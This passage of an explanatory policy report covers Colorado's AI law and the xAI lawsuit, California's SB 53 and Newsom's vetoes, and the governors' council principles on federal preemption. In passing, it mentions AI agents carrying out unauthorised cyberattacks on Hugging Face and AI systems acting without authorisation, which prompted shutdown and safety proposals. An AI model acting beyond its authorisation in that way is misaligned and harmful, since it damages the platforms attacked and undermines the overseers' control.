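After the Senate removed the moratorium, Polis called a special session for August 2025, partly to deal with the AI law. He was worried about its cost to businesses and to state and local governments, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). Lawmakers could not agree on changes, so they only moved the law's start date to 30 June 2026. Polis then asked a working group of industry and consumer representatives to find a compromise. Trump's executive order, which named Colorado's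 law, added to the pressure, and Polis cited the risk of losing broadband money as one reason to reach agreement.

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing the company to alter its chatbot, Grok, to promote the state's views. It also argues that the law is too vague and regulates business outside Colorado. The complaint quotes Polis's signing letter as evidence that the law was flawed from the start, although the quoted passages concern innovation and competition, not the Constitution.

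The Justice Department (2026) joined the suit on 24 April. It alleged that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. This was the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state AI regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

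The court has not ruled on these arguments. Three days after the intervention, a magistrate judge approved a stay that all sides had accepted. It bars Weiser from enforcing the law, or any replacement passed that session, against violations that occur before the court rules on a request by xAI for an injunction or in the two weeks after. By mid-November the docket showed no such request. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the repeal of the old law to amend its complaint, but the order, as reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), counts the 28 days from the adoption of final state rules.

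Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It had passed the two chambers by a combined 91 votes to 7. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, described it as a bill "nobody's thrilled with but that everyone can live with", according to The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* (2026). Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, compares the two laws in detail, and the main differences are these:

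| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No separate duty of care |
| Developers' documents | Information for impact assessments, plus a public summary of systems and risks | Intended and harmful uses, types of training data, known limits, monitoring instructions |
| Deployers' internal checks | Risk programme, impact assessments, yearly reviews | None of these, but records kept for three years |
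| Notice to consumers | Notice when AI is a substantial factor in a decision | Notice before use, plus an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
| Correction and appeal | Data correction, and human review if technically feasible | Data correction, and human review if commercially reasonable |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix a violation |

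Discrimination by AI remains illegal under Colorado's ordinary civil rights laws, and the 2026 law divides liability between developer and deployer according to their responsibility. The 2024 law required companies to look for discrimination in advance, while the 2026 law mostly helps people discover and challenge a decision after it has gone against them. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticises the loss of the testing requirements and the number of exempt industries.

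The remaining rights could still help people. Michelle Daily, who applied for scientific writing jobs at 60 and got no interviews, told legislators that AI programs had rejected her for having too much experience. She called the bill "not ideal" but thought its right to human review would have helped her.

SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 if the attorney general finishes the required rules by then, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026). His office held a hearing on the rules on 26 October. The court's stay also covers the new law, so it may take effect before the attorney general can enforce it.

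SB 24-205 never took effect, so a moratorium would not have taken away any protections Coloradans had in practice. It would instead have blocked enforcement of the milder replacement, if the legislature had still written one. Colorado's experience supports Weiser's view that states can fix bad laws themselves, though the fix took two years and came under federal pressure.

### Did Polis change his mind?

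Polis is not known to have publicly withdrawn his support for a moratorium. Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025) reported that he had "initially supported" one and still backed a national framework. The word "initially" suggests a change, but Axios quoted no retraction. By then he was also telling reporters that the prospect of a new Colorado bill encouraged him.

The day after Trump signed the executive order in December 2025, Polis's office called for "a comprehensive, nationwide regulatory structure" with consumer protections. He was "very frustrated" with Congress and warned that the longer it "dithers, the more patchwork approach we will see". He did not ask for a pause in the meantime. He seems to have stopped pressing for a moratorium without renouncing it.

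That December statement is his latest known comment on national AI rules as he prepares to leave office in January 2027. His position is now closer to Weiser's than it was in May 2025, since he was asking Congress for protections while Colorado rewrote its own law. It still differs somewhat from that of Gavin Newsom, who opposed the moratorium from the start.

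## What did Gavin Newsom oppose, and what national standard would governors accept?

Gavin Newsom, like Polis, complained that Congress had failed to regulate AI, but he disagreed with Polis about state laws and wanted California's to stay in force until the federal government offered protections at least as strong. By late 2026, a bipartisan group of governors was also asking Congress for federal rules, while warning it to be careful about overriding the states.

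### Newsom's objections in 2025

Newsom attacked the moratorium on 17 June 2025, ten days before the Republican governors sent their letter. In a press release, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), the California governor's office said the moratorium threatened bans on AI-generated child pornography, bans on sexual deepfakes, and a measure against robocall scams aimed at the elderly. The office also listed other AI laws that Newsom had signed in 2024, on watermarks for AI content, performers' digital likenesses and election deepfakes.

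The child pornography example is weak, as it was when Sanders used it, because the House text exempted provisions that carried criminal penalties. The watermarking law was a better example. From 2026, California would require companies to provide ways to detect AI-generated content and to disclose information about their training data, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). Because these duties apply only to AI and do nothing to speed its adoption, the House text would almost certainly have made them unenforceable before they took effect.

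When Trump signed his executive order in December, Newsom attacked the president's motives more than his legal authority. He said that Trump and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, were "running a con". His office's press release, *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*, accuses Trump of trying to enrich himself and his associates but identifies no particular deal. More usefully, it argues that Republicans in Washington had shown they could not pass "even the most basic consumer protections" on AI, so giving them sole control would in practice mean no safeguards. While DeSantis had objected that a president cannot preempt state law by order, Newsom's office objected to what it expected these politicians to do with the power. That left room for a national standard written by a Congress more willing to regulate.

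The December release also defended newer California laws. It listed rules on frontier models (the most advanced AI models) and protocols to protect children from self-harm, both of which California had enacted that autumn, after the Senate struck the moratorium.

### What SB 53 requires

The law on frontier models is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Center Forward (2026), a centrist policy organisation, calls it the most comprehensive AI regulation in any state at the time. Newsom signed it in September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026. If the House moratorium had become law, he could still have signed SB 53, but California could not have enforced it until 2035.

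The statute covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only the largest training runs reached when the law passed. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law is mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its main requirements are these:

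- Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must follow it.
- Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add a summary of their risk assessments.
- Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
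- Developers may not retaliate against employees who warn about catastrophic dangers.

SB 53 lets a company largely choose its own safety measures, but the company must disclose them and can face penalties for breaking its own plan. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. The law does not require state approval before a model is released, and it does not require an outside audit.

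In his signing message for SB 53, Newsom wrote that if the federal government adopted standards that maintained or exceeded the law's protections, California would have to act again to align the two, so that businesses did not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. The law already allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to let developers meet their state incident reporting duty by complying with a federal one, if the federal duty is substantially equivalent or stricter.

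Newsom was therefore not arguing that California should always be able to set its own frontier rules. His condition resembles Weiser's in Colorado, whereas Polis had been willing to suspend state laws before a national standard was in place. But Newsom did not promise in his message to repeal SB 53, which only the legislature could do.

### The AI bills Newsom vetoed

In September 2024, a year before he signed SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on frontier AI models. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required their developers to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He thought it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models caused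 the same harms. But he wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to recommend something better. They published their final report on the day he attacked the moratorium, and SB 53 followed the report's emphasis on transparency.

Newsom vetoed two more AI bills in October 2025. AB 1064 would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He feared the bill was broad enough to ban minors from using such products altogether, and he signed a narrower law on chatbot safety instead. SB 7 would have restricted how employers use automated systems to discipline and fire workers, and he considered it too broad as well.

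These vetoes are consistent with his opposition to the moratorium. He thought California should decide which AI rules it had, and the state's constitution gives the governor a part in that decision. The vetoes also weaken the claim that only Congress can restrain California's legislature. They do not resolve the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, because companies still have to comply with whatever bills become law.

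Newsom has since moved towards the bill he rejected. On 18 September 2026, amid alarm over AI systems acting without authorisation, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of SB 1047. He may also have had a national audience in mind, as Curi (2026) calls him a presumptive presidential candidate in *2028 Democrats like Newsom and Pritzker lean in on AI safety*.

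### California's rules outside California

Two months later, on 18 November, Newsom went further and proposed giving the state the power to shut down AI systems in an emergency. Developers would have to meet baseline safety standards and accept third-party oversight, and the state would cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. His office announced the proposal in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). "We're showing the country what responsible leadership looks like," he said, as quoted in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

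Opponents of state regulation object that California's rules can become national rules that no one outside the state voted for. In December 2025, Newsom's office counted 33 of the world's top 50 privately held AI companies in California. A developer normally trains one model and sells it everywhere, so it can hardly follow California's training rules only for Californian customers. Trump's White House made a related argument in its March 2026 framework, which proposed that states not regulate AI development because of interstate commerce and national security, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*.

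The objection is stronger for some rules than for others. SB 53 makes companies publish safety plans, which people in Texas can read too, and this does Texas no harm. But if a California official had the power to shut down a model that hospitals and businesses in other states relied on, those states would bear much of the harm from a shutdown, and their voters would have had no say in it. California could reply that an uncontrolled model would also affect other states. That is a good reason for someone to have the power, but it is a better argument for giving it to the federal government than to California.

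Newsom is not known to have said whether the Obernolte–Trahan draft or any other 2026 federal proposal would meet the condition in his signing message.

### Spencer Cox's division of the work

Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, signed the Republican letter of June 2025, which cited his state's disclosure law. At a Politico event in Washington in February 2026, he supported the Trump administration's drive to speed up American AI but said that Utah would act against companies "selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". Nextgov/FCW's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* reported that he distinguished such companies from those developing models to compete with China.

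Cox predicted that the Supreme Court would back him. That is plausible if Utah faces only an executive order, but much less certain if Congress passes a law that clearly overrides state rules on chatbots.

By September Cox wanted Washington to regulate AI development as well as encourage it. AI agents had recently carried out unauthorised cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Cox said on television that he was "embarrassed" by how Congress had responded to almost everything. On 14 September he asked Congress on social media for "a consistent national framework for the development of frontier AI". According to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*, he wanted it to include mandatory reports of safety incidents, protection for employees who raise concerns, independent evaluations of the most advanced models, and a block on selling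 necessary components to China. He did not want to halt AI development.

Two of those items, incident reports and protection for employees, were already law in California under SB 53. A conservative Republican was therefore asking Congress to adopt part of what Newsom had signed, which makes it harder to dismiss these duties as unique to California. Gehrke (2026) reports in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* that other Republican governors joined Democrats in urging federal guardrails.

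Their party's leaders in Washington were less receptive. Trump wrote on the day of Cox's appeal that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was open to "light touch" regulation, KSL reported, and House Speaker Mike Johnson had said companies were primarily responsible for safety.

### The governors' council and its principles

Governors as a group had been slow to take a position. The National Governors Association was not among the five organisations of state and local officials that responded to Trump's executive order in NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025). The association's chair, Wes Moore of Maryland, a Democrat, did not announce a bipartisan group on AI until October 2026. In the absence of federal leadership, he said, "the governors cannot just sit on our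 hands" (Sloan, 2026, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*).

The group became the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance. It is led by two Democrats, Moore and Josh Stein of North Carolina, and two Republicans, Cox and Mike Braun of Indiana. Braun had not signed the 2025 Republican letter. The National Governors Association published the council's principles on 22 November 2026 and hoped they would inform the next Congress, according to its *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026).

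The council would have the federal government handle national and international risks from AI development. States would keep the flexibility to protect residents and govern how people and organisations use AI. According to *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the governors also want policies that advance innovation and protect the public, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The safeguards they want would match credible evidence of risk and be reviewed regularly as the technology changes. They want federal and state rules that do not duplicate or contradict each other, or favour large companies over small ones.

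They also want independent safety reviews of advanced models and want developers to report serious security breaches and safety incidents. The council differs from the White House more on these requests than on how to divide responsibility between the federal government and the states. Both would leave the regulation of AI development to the federal government, but the council wants the federal government to act on that authority. The White House framework recommended no new federal body to write AI rules and relied on existing regulators and industry-led standards.

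The White House and the council also disagree about how far states may regulate the use of AI. The White House would preserve generally applicable state laws that protect children and consumers, but would stop states from placing undue burdens on lawful uses of AI. Under that approach, Utah could keep its ordinary consumer protection law but might have to defend a rule written only for chatbots, the kind of rule that the council's principles would leave to the states.

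In a television interview, the four governors urged Congress to be careful about overriding state AI laws and to work with states on national standards. The warning is fairly mild, and the six principles, as Stanciuc summarises them, contain no separate guarantee for laws already passed. For that, the governors relied on the association's standing Principles of Federalism, saying they would judge any attempt at preemption against them, according to Charles (2026) in *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI*.

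The National Governors Association revised those older principles in September 2026 and named AI as a possible area of conflict with Washington. They accept that Congress may preempt state law but want this to be "the exception rather than the rule". When Congress does it, federal legislation should:

- accommodate earlier state actions "where possible"
- let states that have developed stricter standards continue to enforce them
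- let states with similar standards keep those as well
- let states enforce the national standard.

This amounts to a federal floor, at least for states that already have their own rules. It protects enacted laws more clearly than future ones, because Congress would have to make room for standards that states "have developed". But the document does not bind Congress, its phrase "where possible" is vague, and it allows Congress to displace additional state laws for "a clearly articulated national interest".

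According to the same document, conditions on federal funding should be relevant to the programme's purpose and proportionate in scale. The 2025 broadband condition would have been hard to justify by that standard, especially if Cantwell was right that it applied to the programme's existing funds as well as the new money.

The association published the November principles, but a council led by four governors developed them, and those four have made the public case for them, so the principles can't be assumed to be the agreed position of all fifty governors. When Moore said governors "from across the country agree", he was referring to AI's opportunities and risks, a claim so broad that almost any governor could accept it. His statement doesn't show that DeSantis, Sanders or Newsom would leave the development of AI to Washington. The federalism principles have more formal weight because they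 become the association's permanent policy once its Executive Committee adopts them.

Congress may act before governors settle the matter. The council addressed its advice to the Congress that takes office in January 2027, but Charles reports that on the day the council published its principles, Obernolte said Congress could still pass his bipartisan bill before the end of the year.

### Would SB 53 survive?

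Under the council's division of state and federal responsibilities, a rule about chatbots for children would clearly be a state matter. The subject of SB 53 would be a federal one, because the law regulates what companies do while developing and releasing frontier models and addresses catastrophes that would cross state borders. The Obernolte–Trahan draft divides responsibilities in a similar way.

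Under the Principles of Federalism, by contrast, Congress should accommodate SB 53 where possible because it was in force before any federal frontier law, and California should be able to keep enforcing any part that is stricter than the federal rules. The governors' published positions would support either reconciling their two documents by asking for a federal floor on development that preserves existing state laws, or deciding that national security justifies a federal ceiling and giving up SB 53.

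Newsom's condition is easier to apply because it depends on what the federal law contains. If Congress passed everything the council and Cox asked for, developers nationwide would have to report incidents, submit to independent reviews and protect employees who raise concerns. Those rules would cover much of SB 53 and add the outside reviews it lacks. If Congress also made companies publish their safety plans, Newsom would have little reason under his own condition to keep separate state requirements. A federal law that only barred states from regulating development would not meet the condition. The Obernolte–Trahan draft falls in between, since it has federal rules but relies on private audits to apply them.

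California may also raise the standard Congress has to match. If its legislature enacts the November proposal, a federal law equal to SB 53 would fall short of California's rules on emergency shutdowns and self-improving systems. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would have to decide whether the offer to align with the federal government still applies to the stricter law.
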